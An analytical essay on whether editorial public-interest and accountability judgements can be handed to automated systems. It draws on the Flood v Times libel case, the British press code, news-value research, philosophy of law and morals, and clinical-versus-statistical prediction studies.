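# Whether public-interest and accountability judgements can be delegated to automated systems

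## What a public-interest judgement is and what delegating it means

A public-interest judgement is a decision to publish, examine or correct something because it matters to people as members of a public, not merely because it interests them. Newspaper editors make such judgements every day. Fact-checkers make them when they pick one claim out of hundreds to check, and judges sometimes have to decide whether an editor got one right. Software now does some of this work. It finds, scores and filters possible stories, and in a few places it publishes them. Delegating a judgement means giving a system part of the decision. The system may only make a suggestion that a reporter can ignore, or it may make the final choice without anyone reviewing it first. Journalists and researchers disagree about how much of these decisions people can delegate, and which parts.

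### A detective's name

In 2006 *The Times* of London was working on a story about ISC Global (UK), a security firm whose clients included high-profile Russians facing extradition requests. An insider at the firm had identified cash payments totalling £20,000 to someone listed in the accounts as "Noah", and had passed a dossier to the newspaper and the Metropolitan Police. Noah might have been Detective Sergeant Flood, who worked in the police Extradition Unit and was a friend of one of the firm's partners. The suspicion was that a police officer was selling confidential information about extraditions, and the paper had to decide whether to name Flood.

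The Times published the story on 2 June 2006, along with Flood's denial. Flood sued for libel, and the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Flood v Times Newspapers Limited* (2012) is useful because the justices had to examine the newspaper's decision in detail. That decision has four parts.

The factual questions were whether the firm had made the payments, whether Noah was this man, and whether the police were looking into it. The police had taken no steps until the newspaper contacted them in April 2006, after which they obtained warrants and searched his home. The central fact could not be established on the day of publication. The police finished their investigation in 2007 and recommended no criminal or disciplinary proceedings.

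The judgement also required a standard, meaning the values, criteria and weights used to judge a case. The law at the time protected a defamatory story if publishing it was in the public interest and the publisher had acted responsibly. Police corruption counted heavily in favour of publishing. The seriousness of the accusation counted both for and against publishing, since a grave allegation is more worth knowing but does more damage if false.

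Weighing the public interest means applying the standard to a particular person. The justices held that naming Flood was justified because his fellow officers would have identified him anyway, and because leaving out his name would have spread suspicion over the rest of his unit. Such reasoning would probably be hard to write into a rulebook in advance, because it depends on how small one police team was. Lord Mance thought courts should give weight to journalists' judgement about how much detail to publish, and Tomlinson (2012), in *Flood v Times Newspapers, Supreme Court allows "Reynolds" appeal*, records that a second justice agreed courts should be slow to interfere with it. Lord Brown found the case difficult and warned that many anonymous denunciations would not be protected. The courts also disagreed with one another. The High Court found for the newspaper, the Court of Appeal found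 for Flood, and the Supreme Court unanimously found for the newspaper.

The last element is answerability, the duty of whoever made a decision to explain it, correct it and bear its consequences. *The Times* was still in court explaining its decision almost six years after it published. The duty also extended to the website copy. The High Court's ruling covered that copy only up to the date when the police finished their investigation, and the Supreme Court put off the question of the later period to another hearing.

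### Lists without a formula

Public-interest judgements would be much easier to delegate to automated systems if "the public interest" had a definition that could be programmed. The British press code contains no such definition, and its handbook, *The Editors' Codebook* (2026), says the concept is "really impossible to define exactly". The Editors' Code of Practice Committee writes both the code and the handbook, and the code binds newspapers and magazines that belong to the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO).

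What editors get instead is a list. The code itself, as published by the Editors' Code of Practice Committee (2026), has seven examples of the public interest:

- exposing crime or serious impropriety
- protecting public health or safety
- protecting the public from misleading acts or statements
- disclosing a failure to meet an obligation
- disclosing a miscarriage of justice
- contributing to a matter of public debate
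- disclosing the concealment of any of these

The list is explicitly open-ended. Editors who rely on it must show that they reasonably believed publishing would serve the public interest and be proportionate to it, and must explain how they reached that decision at the time. The handbook recommends making a short written record on the day. A story can override the interests of a child under 16 only if the public interest is "exceptional", a standard with no numerical threshold.

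The committee also rejects the idea that the public interest is whatever the public is interested in. But it does not require every story to serve the public interest. Many stories run because they are entertaining, and editors do not have to justify them if they break no rule. Under the code, the public interest serves only to excuse conduct that the rules would otherwise forbid, such as going undercover or intruding on someone's private life. Editors also use the idea more broadly, to decide what deserves coverage, and most proposals for automation concern that broader use.

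Even the parts of the code that look as if a machine could check them can require judgement. For example, the code allows no public-interest exception for inaccuracy, or for paying a witness once criminal proceedings are active. But the ban on payments depends on whether the person could "reasonably be expected" to be called as a witness, and according to the handbook, editors sometimes have to judge this for themselves.

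English libel law takes a similar shape. Section 4 of the *Defamation Act 2013*, which replaced the defence *The Times* had used, has two conditions. The statement must be on a matter of public interest, or part of a statement that is, and the defendant must have reasonably believed that publishing it was in the public interest. The defence protects such a story even if the publisher cannot, at the time, prove it true, according to an Oxford University Press law textbook for journalists. The court must consider "all the circumstances of the case" and make whatever allowance for editorial judgement it thinks appropriate. The explanatory notes to the Act state that the section does not attempt to define the public interest, and that the older test it reflects had a subjective element (what the defendant believed) and an objective one (whether that belief was reasonable).

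Both texts tell a decision-maker what to consider, but neither gives weights, a threshold or a procedure that would lead two careful people to the same answer. Software may still be able to do the task, since a system can learn to imitate decisions that nobody has reduced to rules. But whoever builds the system must supply the missing weights, on purpose or by accident.

### Two senses of accountability

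Journalists use "accountability" in two senses, and people arguing about automation easily confuse them. The first is the press's job of calling the powerful to account. In *The Struggle for News Value in the Digital Era*, Harcup (2023) starts from the liberal theory that a free press acts as society's watchdog, while granting that people contest nearly every word of it. A watchdog judgement is a decision that a powerful person or institution should face examination and explain itself. The second sense is the answerability of journalists themselves.

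The Flood story involved both. *The Times* made a watchdog judgement about a detective, and equally about a police force that had not begun to investigate him, and then had to answer for that judgement. The Supreme Court accepted that getting the allegations properly investigated was a legitimate aim.

In *Values as Problems, Principles, and Tensions in Sociotechnical System Design for Journalism*, a review of 93 studies of newsroom tools, Nishal and Diakopoulos (2025) found the same double meaning. Designers treated accountability both as a problem to solve, by helping reporters investigate others, and as a requirement that users be able to hold the software itself to account. A tool can do well at the first but badly at the second, for example if it finds corrupt officials but cannot show why it picked them.

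### What makes something news

Most editorial decisions never reach a court or a regulator. In these decisions, editors choose stories by news values, which are the features, such as impact, timeliness and conflict, that journalists use to judge whether an event is news. Journalists asked to define news sometimes reply that they know it when they see it, so scholars have tried to work out the criteria.

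The classic attempt to define newsworthiness is *The Structure of Foreign News* (Galtung and Ruge, 1965), which examines how four Norwegian newspapers covered crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus and proposes a definition made up of twelve factors. One of its hypotheses, additivity, is that the more of these factors an event satisfies, the more likely it is to become news. Together, the factors and this hypothesis come close to a program for scoring events.

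Harcup and O'Neill later tested the 1965 list against British papers. Their paper *What is news?* (2016) describes their first revision, from 2001, which drew on the main stories in *The Sun*, the *Daily Mail* and the *Daily Telegraph* during one month of 1999. That revision listed ten values: the power elite, celebrity, entertainment, surprise, bad news, good news, magnitude, relevance, follow-ups to existing stories, and the newspaper's own agenda. The second revision, based on ten titles over a week in November 2014, included "shareability", for stories that seem likely to get people sharing and commenting on social media.

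These lists are meant to describe what newspapers print, and they are poor guides to what newspapers ought to print. Celebrity, for example, is a news value but hardly ever a public-interest reason to publish. Harcup remarks that if news tracked objective importance, the climate emergency would lead every bulletin every day. The Flood story would have scored well on the 2001 list, at least for the power elite and for bad news, but the score would not have helped an editor decide whether to print his name. A system that learns editors' choices from newspaper archives will therefore learn choices made for a mixture of reasons, including public service, habit and commerce, and somebody has to separate them.

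A further difficulty is that journalists take some news values so much for granted that they rarely put them into words, as Schultz found in a study of Danish television journalists cited by Harcup and O'Neill. Harcup and O'Neill also stress luck. A planned story may fall through and be replaced by one the editor had rejected, which no list of news values will predict.

When researchers at City, University of London asked journalists what they valued in their work, the answers were more high-minded than the content of newspapers. Komatsu, Gutierrez Lopez and colleagues interviewed 11 journalists working in the UK for *AI should embody our values* (2020). Each described a story of their own that they considered important, then picked the four or five values that had mattered most in making it, mainly from a deck of 16 cards. Nine chose truth, eight originality, seven the public interest, five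 credibility, four trust, three impartiality, three accountability and two transparency. Nobody chose privacy or independence.

This ranking comes from eleven people who chose from a deck somebody else wrote while thinking about work they were proud of, so it cannot show what journalists in general value, and the researchers are careful not to claim that it does. The participants' disagreement is more informative than the ranking. One reporter, under the pseudonym Greg, thought celebrity journalism might interest the public but helped nobody. Another, Tim, had colleagues who would defend coverage of the royal family as a matter of public interest. A designer building "the public interest" into a tool for these eleven people would have to choose between these views.

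### How much to hand over

Delegation comes in degrees, and four are enough to sort most newsroom systems.

In the lightest form of delegation, a system suggests ideas and a journalist chooses among them. Greg saw nothing wrong with a program that suggested ideas from acclaimed investigations in other countries, as long as the journalist still chose the story. Designers often recommend the same restraint. Nishal and Diakopoulos, for example, describe tools that offer reporters varied leads without pushing one. Even this arrangement involves some delegation. Nishal and Diakopoulos cite research by de Haan and colleagues in which journalists gave up some of their autonomy without noticing, as AI tools subtly changed how they gathered news.

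Next, a system ranks or filters material. Another journalist in the City interviews, Michael, described an investigation into sexual misconduct by doctors in a big city, in which reporters used AI to narrow thousands of doctors' records to a number they could read. He thought this was suitable for work that does not need complete accuracy. That seems right for finding some guilty doctors but not for counting them all, because nobody reads the records the filter removes.

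At the third step, the system decides and a person reviews. Human review here means a check by someone who can change or stop an output before it takes effect. David, a journalist who worked on live election results, described a modest example to Komatsu and colleagues. Automatic checks flagged figures that looked wrong, and a person then verified them. The software decided only a narrow question of fact. The equivalent for a public-interest judgement would be a system that picks the lead story and an editor who approves or rejects it.

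At the fourth and last step, the system decides alone. A site would be at this step if its software wrote up every court filing above a certain score and published the result immediately. Alaska News, where an AI agent selects, writes and publishes stories, is at or near this end of the scale. The difference between the third and fourth steps also matters in law, because the EU's rule on labelling AI-generated text exempts text that a human has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility.

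The steps measure how far a person has withdrawn from the decision, which is not quite the same as how much the machine determines the outcome. A filter that discards 9,900 of 10,000 documents is lower on the scale than a system that picks ten stories for an editor to approve, but the filter may shape the news more.

Each of these arrangements raises the questions of whether the system can apply the standard, who sets and revises it, and who is accountable for the result.

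A system might apply its standard almost perfectly, but if that standard is shareability, its accuracy does not make it a good judge of the public interest. It therefore also matters who sets the standard. For the British press, this is fairly clear at present. A committee of editors, lay members and IPSO's own leadership writes the code, and has amended it more than 30 times since 1991. If public-interest values change with time, as one of the City interviewees held, a newsroom system also needs somebody to write and amend its standard, and it may be unclear whether that is the editor, the engineer or the company that sold the software.

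On the third question, the existing rules assume that a person made the judgement. IPSO asks for an account of how the editor decided. The libel defence requires the defendant to have actually held the relevant belief when the story was published, and section 4 does not provide for a story that nobody read before publication. In Flood's case the judges could examine what the journalists had believed in June 2006 and on what evidence, but it is not obvious whose belief they would have examined if a system had published his name by itself.

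## The argument that public-interest values need human direction

Journalists often hold that software can collect and sort material for them, but that a person must decide what matters. Chua (2026), in *Judgment Call*, calls this "broadly true": AI can spot patterns, and only people can tell which of them are important. Gina Chua works at the Tow-Knight Center and used to run the *Asian Wall Street Journal* in Hong Kong. The reasoning behind the view has four premises:

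1. What counts as the public interest changes with time, place and audience.
2. An automated system applies whatever standard its rules, training data or instructions have fixed.
3. Some new cases call for revising the standard, not applying it.
4. A revision is legitimate only when someone answerable to the public makes it.

Therefore humans must direct the system.

No single writer defends all four. The support comes from philosophy, legal theory, computing and journalism studies, and several of the contributors never wrote about news software.

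The conclusion is also ambiguous, because "direct" could mean that a person makes or approves every decision, or only that people set the standard and change it when necessary while the system handles the cases. A newsroom could meet the second requirement and still publish stories that nobody there has read.

### Does the public interest change?

News judgement varies from place to place. In the 1990s and early 2000s, Chua's readers were busy businesspeople who wanted news about Asia that *The Wall Street Journal* in New York would have considered marginal. They had less use for advice on spending a weekend in Manhattan. Two good editors at sister papers could rightly choose different front pages from the same day's events.

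But much of this variation has little to do with values. Chua divides news judgement into fundamental and situational factors. She counts commitments to truth and to serving the public as fundamental, and doesn't propose giving them up. The situational factors are limits on space, staff and readers' attention. She had about 80 journalists and an average of 24 pages to fill, so she passed over promising ideas and cut stories to fit. She thinks much of what editors call news judgement is a reasonable response to these limits, which AI is about to change.

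Free web space weakens the argument for human direction a little. If a newspaper used to reject stories that interested only a few hundred readers, someone can now lower a threshold in the software and leave it there, without anyone having to rethink what the public is owed.

*Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) gives a reason to expect that some values will stay unsettled whatever happens to the limits. A concept is essentially contested if using it properly inevitably involves endless disputes about its proper use, with respectable arguments on each side. Gallie imagined a championship in a game like skittles, with no points and no official judges. One team bowls mainly for speed, another for direction, and others for height, swerve or spin. Each team's supporters believe that it plays the game best. They are arguing about the same game because every team models its play on the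 same admired original. But they give different weights to the qualities that made the original good, and no general principle can rank those weightings.

Gallie's real examples were art, democracy, social justice and belonging to a religion. He did not discuss the public interest, but it fits most of his conditions. To say that a story serves the public interest is to praise it. The idea has several components, such as exposing crime and protecting health, and editors rank them differently. In the City interviews, Greg had doubts about celebrity journalism while Tim's colleagues defended royal coverage, which is a disagreement of this kind. The admired original is less obvious. For democracy, Gallie accepted a loose one, a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality. A tradition of reporting that exposed corruption might serve as the original for news.

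A contested standard can still be stable. Two camps could argue about royal coverage for a century without either changing its position, and a newsroom could then pick a side and program it. Gallie treated disagreement and instability as separate conditions. The first is that people can rank the concept's components in rival orders of importance. The second is that the concept is "open", meaning that changing circumstances modify it in ways nobody can prescribe or predict. He explained in a footnote that he wanted both because, with rival rankings alone, experience might eventually show that one was more acceptable to everybody. Openness rules this out, because future circumstances may reveal merits that nobody had noticed.

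Premise 1 therefore depends on openness. Gallie wrote that a person's proper use of such a concept in one situation is "no sure guide" to the same person's next use of it. This is consistent with a system trained on editors' past choices predicting nearly all routine ones correctly, since most days in a newsroom resemble earlier days. The system would go wrong where circumstances had shifted, and Gallie did not estimate how often that happens. The British press code gives a rough indication, since its committee amends it about once a year on average, and software could easily be updated that often.

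Gallie also thought the dispute could be worth having. In his example, the speed bowlers got better because they were trying to win over supporters of the team that bowled straight. If news works the same way, selling a single scoring system to every newsroom would do some harm even if its weights were sensible, because it would end the competition between weightings. This is an objection to uniformity more than to automation, since several systems with different weights would avoid the problem.

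### How fixed is an automated standard?

ELIZA, a program that the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, is one of the clearest examples of a system with a fixed standard. It could imitate a psychotherapist in typed conversation. According to *The Limits of Computation*, an essay on the program, ELIZA scanned a sentence from left to right, looked up each word in a dictionary of keywords, and applied the rules attached to the keywords it found. Weizenbaum had ranked the keywords beforehand, with "everybody" above "I", so a complaint about everybody could produce a question about who in particular the person was thinking of.

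Weizenbaum didn't expect better programming to produce a machine that understood language in general. Angus (1979) recounts in *Wisdom and Machines* that Weizenbaum thought no general solution was possible, because everyday conversation depends on its context.

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy makes a related point about moral reasons. He defends moral particularism, a family of views that oppose basing morality on principles. His main argument, the holism of reasons, is that a fact that counts in favour of an action in one case may count against it, or not count at all, in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark. Its humour is often a reason to make it, but may cease to be a reason if the remark is also offensive, and may count for more than usual if the mood in the room is too gloomy.

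News decisions follow this pattern too. The size of a police unit is normally irrelevant to whether a newspaper should print an officer's name, but in the Flood case it was a reason to print the name.

A simple scoring formula cannot capture this. Galtung and Ruge's hypothesis that news factors add up corresponds to a score like

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

where each x is 1 if the story has a certain feature and 0 if it does not, and each w is the weight of that feature. A feature with a positive weight raises the score of every story that has it. But the formula is easy to repair. If the designer adds a term for the two features together, w₁₂x₁x₂, the effect of the first feature becomes w₁ + w₁₂x₂. That effect can be positive when the second feature is absent and negative when it is present. Philosophers who believe in principles answer Dancy in much the same way. They accept that reasons depend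 on context, and reply that the dependence may itself follow a pattern that someone could write down.

Some particularists hold that no finite formula can take all the reasons in a case and return the right verdict. A trained neural network is a finite formula, however large, so on this view it could at best approximate that verdict. The philosopher Selim Berker has objected that particularism makes it hard to understand what "counting in favour" of an action means, since nothing general connects the reasons to the verdict. The issue may not matter much for a newsroom, because an editor's verdicts are approximations too.

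Dancy's own work supports premise 2 less than one might expect. In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), he defended the view that someone can learn moral concepts from instances, even if those instances lack the kind of similarity that only a believer in principles could accept. He has also suggested that neural networks might show how someone could classify cases in this way. Guarini's *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010) uses simple networks that classify moral cases to cast doubt on this suggestion. Whoever is right, a particularist has little basis for objecting to a system because it learned from examples instead of rules.

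Large language models (LLMs), which produce text in reply to instructions, weaken premise 2 further. An editor can tell an LLM in ordinary English that the newspaper avoids naming people under suspicion unless silence would harm others, and then give it the facts about a police unit. The model's answer may be wrong, but it can take account of a combination of facts that nobody listed in advance, which ELIZA could not do.

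The premise is true in the sense that the system's way of responding to context stays fixed. An LLM's trained weights normally don't change while it works through a day's court filings, nor do its instructions until someone rewrites them. Its answers vary from case to case, but its training and instructions determine how they vary.

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith argued in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that computers lack judgement, by which he meant deliberation by someone who is committed to getting the world right and takes responsibility for doing so. He called the calculation that computers do well "reckoning". A system could process every fact about a detective and still have no stake in whether he was innocent. Smith may be right, but a newsroom might be able to rely on the commitment of the people who write the standard and leave the reckoning to a machine.

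The standard can also change. Engineers can retrain a model, and an editor can rewrite its instructions in a few minutes. In some systems the results change without anyone doing either. *So Who Edits Google?* (Alcala, 2014) explains that Google's PageRank algorithm treated links between web pages as votes for the pages' value. Its rankings could therefore change whenever people added links. If a news site retrained its software on clicks, the software's weights would change too. Such a system does adapt, but its criteria for importance may change a great deal without anyone deciding that they should.

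### Applying a standard and revising it

Premise 3 comes from legal theory, specifically from an imaginary rule that no one may take a vehicle into the park. H.L.A. Hart discussed the rule in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). The rule plainly covers cars, buses and motorcycles, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car.

Hart saw a deeper problem than the vagueness of the word "vehicle". The people who made the rule had decided that quiet in the park was worth excluding cars, but had not considered whether it was worth more than children's pleasure in their toys. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so their aims are partly unformed. Whoever rules on the toy car has to choose between the two interests, which makes the aim more definite. A lawmaker could avoid the choice by defining "vehicle" rigidly in advance,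 but this would settle the matter "in the dark", much as Facebook's nudity rule turned out in 2016 to cover a famous war photograph.

Learning from examples does not solve the problem. Hart imagined a father who takes off his hat on entering a church and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The boy has to work out what to copy, including whether it matters which hand his father used or where he put the hat. Software that learns from old front pages also has to infer which features of past decisions mattered. If a question has never come up, the archive may hold no decision to copy.

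An LLM could still answer the question about the toy car, perhaps well, and Hart's argument doesn't show that it would answer badly. But the answer settles a conflict between two interests, and if the town simply enforces it, no official has decided how to settle that conflict.

Hart's example also challenges the premise that applying a standard and revising it are separate activities, because a ruling on the toy car does some of both. Schauer (2008) explains in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that Hart thought rules had a core of clear applications and a penumbra of doubtful ones. Hart's critic Lon Fuller went further and insisted that a rule's wording could never settle any case by itself. Fuller's counterexample was a military truck that local people want to put up in the park as a war memorial. The truck is obviously a vehicle, but it's far from obvious that the rule should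 keep it out. If even the clear cases depend on purpose, any case might require rethinking the rule, which is probably the best argument for having a person look at every case.

Hart did not draw that conclusion. He thought most cases went smoothly, and he described several ways in which the law copes with the others. Where few circumstances could change people's judgement of an act, as with killing, the law sets a rule with a short list of exceptions. Where cases vary too much for that, a legislature may set a vague standard, such as a "fair rate", and leave an expert body to write the detailed rules. Where the standard is reasonable care, each person applies it and a court may correct the result afterwards. None of these arrangements requires officials to approve each act beforehand.

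Decisions about the public interest look most like decisions about reasonable care. Editors weigh the circumstances, and regulators or judges sometimes tell them later that they were wrong. A newsroom could supervise software in the same way, letting it decide and correcting it afterwards. That seems fine for choosing between two routine council stories, but a later correction would help a detective much less if the paper had already published their name.

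Human editors also apply stale standards. Chua's example is *The New York Times* and its coverage of gay New Yorkers in the 1970s and 1980s. She classes it among failures caused by blind spots or unconscious bias, rather than decisions forced by a lack of space or staff. She gives the example one sentence and cites no study of the coverage, so it illustrates the point but is weak evidence for it. If she is right, software trained on the paper's archive from those years would probably have learned to pass over the stories the editors passed over, as we would expect from premise 2. Unlike the software, the editors could have changed their minds at any time.

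The standard may not have needed revising. The newspaper may already have aimed to serve the New York public, which included gay people. If so, its editors were applying a good standard badly, and counting which groups appeared in the paper might have shown them the gap sooner than their own judgement did. Premise 3 is true, and I think Hart's toy car example is enough to establish it, but people who can revise a standard won't necessarily do so in time.

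### Who may change the standard?

Weizenbaum's most durable argument was about whether computers should be given certain jobs, more than whether they could do them. In a passage from his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), quoted in Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025), he accepted that flying a plane on automatic pilot was a proper job for a machine. He also accepted that a computer could interview psychiatric patients and write up their profiles, but he questioned whether it was appropriate to give it that job. Computers could also make judicial decisions and might sometimes get them right, he wrote, but always "on bases no human being should be willing to accept." The Social Science Research Council's short summary of the book, also titled *Computer Power and Human Reason*, describes this as the difference between deciding, which a programmer can turn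 into computation, and choosing, which takes judgement.

Weizenbaum already granted that the machine could succeed, so better AI does not refute his argument. But the argument applies more strongly to some decisions than to others, because he was most concerned about work that involves respect, understanding and love between people. Deciding whether to name a suspect involves these to some extent, but deciding whether a report of contaminated water deserves a story involves them much less. A resident who stopped drinking the water because a program had flagged the report would have little reason to object to how the program found it.

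Another of his worries bears more directly on premise 4. In 1972 he wrote that humans were no longer responsible for "what the machine says", which left people with no basis for challenging it. Whether existing law and newsroom practice leave such a gap is a separate question, but he was surely right that people who object to a standard need someone to hear the objection.

Matt Carlson, a journalism scholar, has studied what happens when software takes over this role from journalists. In *Automating judgment?* (2018), he distinguishes algorithmic judgement from professional judgement, and traces the appeal of algorithmic judgement to the beliefs that human subjectivity is suspect and that algorithms are objective. His *Automating Authority?* (2016) had already discussed both beliefs as they appeared in a computer science paper on choosing front-page stories. The computer science paper's opening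 paragraph justified the new algorithm on the grounds that editors may pick worthless news by mistake or to suit their own opinions.

The way people make algorithms shows that they are not objective. Alcala points out that algorithms contain the judgements of their designers, who remain out of sight. When *The New York Times* launched a news feed called Watching in 2014, it promised that editors, not algorithms, would choose what appeared there. The reporter who announced the feed named himself and a colleague as its leaders. By contrast, Google and Facebook had no masthead, and readers did not know who had decided how to rank the news.

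This is a problem for the argument as well as for Google. People were directing Google's rankings all along, so if the rankings lacked legitimacy, the reason cannot have been a lack of human direction. It must have been something closer to a lack of answerability. An anonymous engineer who adjusts the weights, for example, is human but does not meet premise 4.

If premise 4 requires real accountability to the whole public, it disqualifies many human editors as well as the software. Nobody elects editors. Carlson notes that they cannot point to specialised knowledge as doctors can, and that their authority rests on a claim to know what is important and to deserve trust in choosing it. He takes the constant criticism of journalists as a sign that their judgements are worth contesting, even though they are often flawed. But readers can contest a judgement for years without changing it, and the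 people whom editors overlook may have the least influence over them, as gay New Yorkers may have found.

On a more modest version of the argument, which is easier to defend, a change to the standard is legitimate only if an identifiable person or organisation adopts it, can explain and reverse it, and will bear the consequences if it goes wrong. Editors meet this test imperfectly, though *The Times* met it in the Flood case. Software cannot meet it alone, since it has no job or money to lose, but it could help revise the standard. For example, an LLM might detect that a news filter keeps rejecting stories about tenants and suggest a new instruction, which an editor could adopt and take responsibility for.

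Gallie's account of changing one's mind helps to explain why the reasons matter as well as the name. In his imaginary championship, a wavering supporter watches a rival team play, sees more clearly what was good about the original team, and switches sides. Supporters who don't switch can still recognise the force of what persuaded him. Similarly, when an editor gives reasons for a new policy on naming suspects, readers who disagree can argue with those reasons, whereas a shift in a model's weights after a week of clicks gives them none to argue with.

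### Every decision, or only the standard?

With these qualifications, the premises support the conclusion that people must control the standard. To establish that people must make every decision, the argument would also have to show that a person must examine every case to find the ones that call for revision.

This argument has some merit. Software may process a toy car as one more vehicle because nothing marks it as a case that the people who wrote the rule overlooked. But editors can also find such cases by reading a sample of what the system rejected, following up complaints, and instructing the system to refer unfamiliar cases to them. They will miss some, but they would also miss some if they read everything, and researchers have found that simple formulas can outperform experts at certain judgements.

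Requiring an editor to approve every story would also limit how much a newsroom could publish. Chua asks what newsrooms should cover if they can produce 50 times as many stories as they do now. With too few editors to approve them all, many stories with small audiences would go unpublished, as they did when paper was scarce. Whether that is a loss depends on the stories, but the four premises do not show that it is always worth accepting.

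To control the standard, the people in charge must know what it is, see enough of the results to notice when it is failing, and have the power to change it. An editor who approves every story from a shortlist may lack all three if a vendor keeps the ranking weights secret and nobody checks what the ranking left out. Another editor might read only one story in twenty but have much more control, because she wrote the instructions, checks the rejected stories every week, and signs the policy.

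She could also write into the standard that a person always makes certain decisions, such as whether to name someone the police have not charged. If the standard turns out to be wrong about a routine council story, she can correct it for the next one, but correcting it after a suspect has been named would not make the name private again.

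## The case for machine help in judgement

Having a person review every case makes most sense if experienced professionals judge cases better than a procedure would. Researchers have tested that assumption since the 1920s, mostly with judgements about parolees, psychiatric patients and students, and the professionals have usually done only as well as the procedures or worse. These studies did not involve news. But some of the procedures that outperformed professionals were simple enough to work out on paper, so the results do not depend on advanced software.

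### Experts against arithmetic

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the comparison of informal and formal prediction back to the sociologist Ernest Burgess's 1928 study of 3,000 Illinois parolees. Burgess took 21 facts about each parolee, such as age, type of crime and number of previous offences, and counted those that experts considered favourable. Prison psychiatrists, who had access to the same facts, made their own predictions.

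*Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), by the psychologist Paul Meehl, compares two psychiatrists' predictions about parole with a count of favourable facts. Pollock quotes the book at length in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. When the psychiatrists predicted success, they were right 85 and 80 per cent of the time, against 76 per cent for the count. When they predicted failure, they were right only 30 and 51 per cent of the time, against 69 per cent for the count. They also left some doubtful cases undecided, while the count produced an answer for everyone. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, gives the count 86 per cent for success and 51 per cent for failure, with ten favourable facts as the dividing line. The psychiatrists had no clear advantage on either set of figures.

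Extra information did not help college counsellors much either. In a study at the University of Minnesota, a clerk predicted the grades of 162 first-year students by putting two numbers, school rank and an aptitude score, into an equation. The counsellors had both numbers, several more tests, an eight-page personal record and an interview with each student. Their predictions correlated with actual grades at .35 for men and .69 for women, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The equation's predictions correlated at .45 and .70. Meehl's book treated these differences as not significant, while the 1996 article calls the difference for men significant.

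Meehl found 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly he chose them, that compared a formula's predictions with those of experts. The formula did about as well as the experts or better in all but one, which Grove and Meehl later reclassified as a tie. Meehl was cautious about generalising because nearly all the studies concerned success in training, reoffending or recovery from psychosis, and he knew little about how skilled the experts were.

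Later reviews covered far more studies. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the two methods were about equal in another 64, and the experts were clearly more accurate in eight. A clear difference meant a gap like that between 50 and 60 per cent accuracy. In most of the studies, the experts had all the formula's information plus more. The researchers had hoped to identify fields in which experts do best, but the eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common, and experience made little difference. A second meta-analysis, from 2006, which Recht summarises, covered 48 predictions, of which 52 per cent favoured statistical methods, 38 per cent were about even and 10 per cent favoured the experts.

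### Why crude formulas work

Most statistical formulas learn their weights from past outcomes. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, asked how much those weights matter. He compared human judges with a formula fitted to imitate the judges, formulas with random weights, a formula with equal weights, and one with weights fitted to real outcomes and then tested on new cases. Even the random formulas counted each variable in the sensible direction, so that better grades never lowered an applicant's score. These are the correlations with what actually happened:

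| Prediction | Judges | Imitation of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Graduate grades, judged by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Graduate grades, judged by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |

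Equal weights beat the judges in all four rows and the fitted weights in three. The figure of .19 is shaky, because Dawes could use the admissions committee's ratings for only 23 of the 111 students. None of the methods predicted very well. But in the first row, simple addition did slightly better than 29 clinical psychologists making a diagnosis from a standard personality test.

Dawes's explanation is that people are good at choosing what information to consider but bad at combining it. In one study he cites, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each, and rated the overall severity of the disease. Their ratings were almost unrelated to how long the patients lived, but a formula combining the features they had recorded did predict survival.

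A simple sum only works if each variable points the same way whatever the values of the others, a condition that often fails in news. Grades roughly meet it, since better marks don't make anyone a worse applicant, but the size of a police unit does not, as the Flood case showed. A simple sum would therefore probably do better at sorting routine court filings than at deciding whether to name a detective.

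### Winning on average

Recht argues that formulas win these contests almost by definition, because researchers score them on averages. Suppose 100 parolees have identical records and 30 of them reoffend. A forecaster gives each of them a probability p of reoffending, and receives a penalty of (p − 1)² for each one who reoffends and p² for each one who does not. Since the records are identical, every parolee gets the same p, and the average penalty is

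0.3(p − 1)² + 0.7p²

This is smallest when p = 0.3, the rate for the group. A psychiatrist who has only those records cannot improve on that number, however perceptive they are. Recht uses the term "metrical determinism" for the idea that choosing how to score the decisions largely settles which procedure will score best.

A real formula has to estimate the 30 per cent from earlier parolees, so it depends on the future resembling the past. Recht warns that such rules become less accurate over time. Technology companies constantly retrain their systems for this reason, but some medical risk scores stay the same for decades, even though they no longer work well after a few years.

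An expert may also know something the formula leaves out. Meehl's example was a Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays but has just broken his leg. A person would lower the forecast. Meehl agreed, but said someone should still record how often experts are right when they say a case is different. If they are right less often than the formula in those cases, they should stop making exceptions.

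Dawes thought making exceptions could be unfair as well as inaccurate. When a university admits someone with a low score because of a special talent, it rejects someone with a higher score, whose talents it may never have looked for. Similarly, when a front page has room for ten stories, an editor who includes one on a hunch displaces another. Recht objects that people affected by a decision care more about what happens to them than about the average, and that a doctor or judge may consider benefits that the scoring leaves out. Dawes's point seems stronger when an editor is choosing ten stories from 500, and Recht's when the editor is deciding whether to print one person's name.

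### How much professionals disagree

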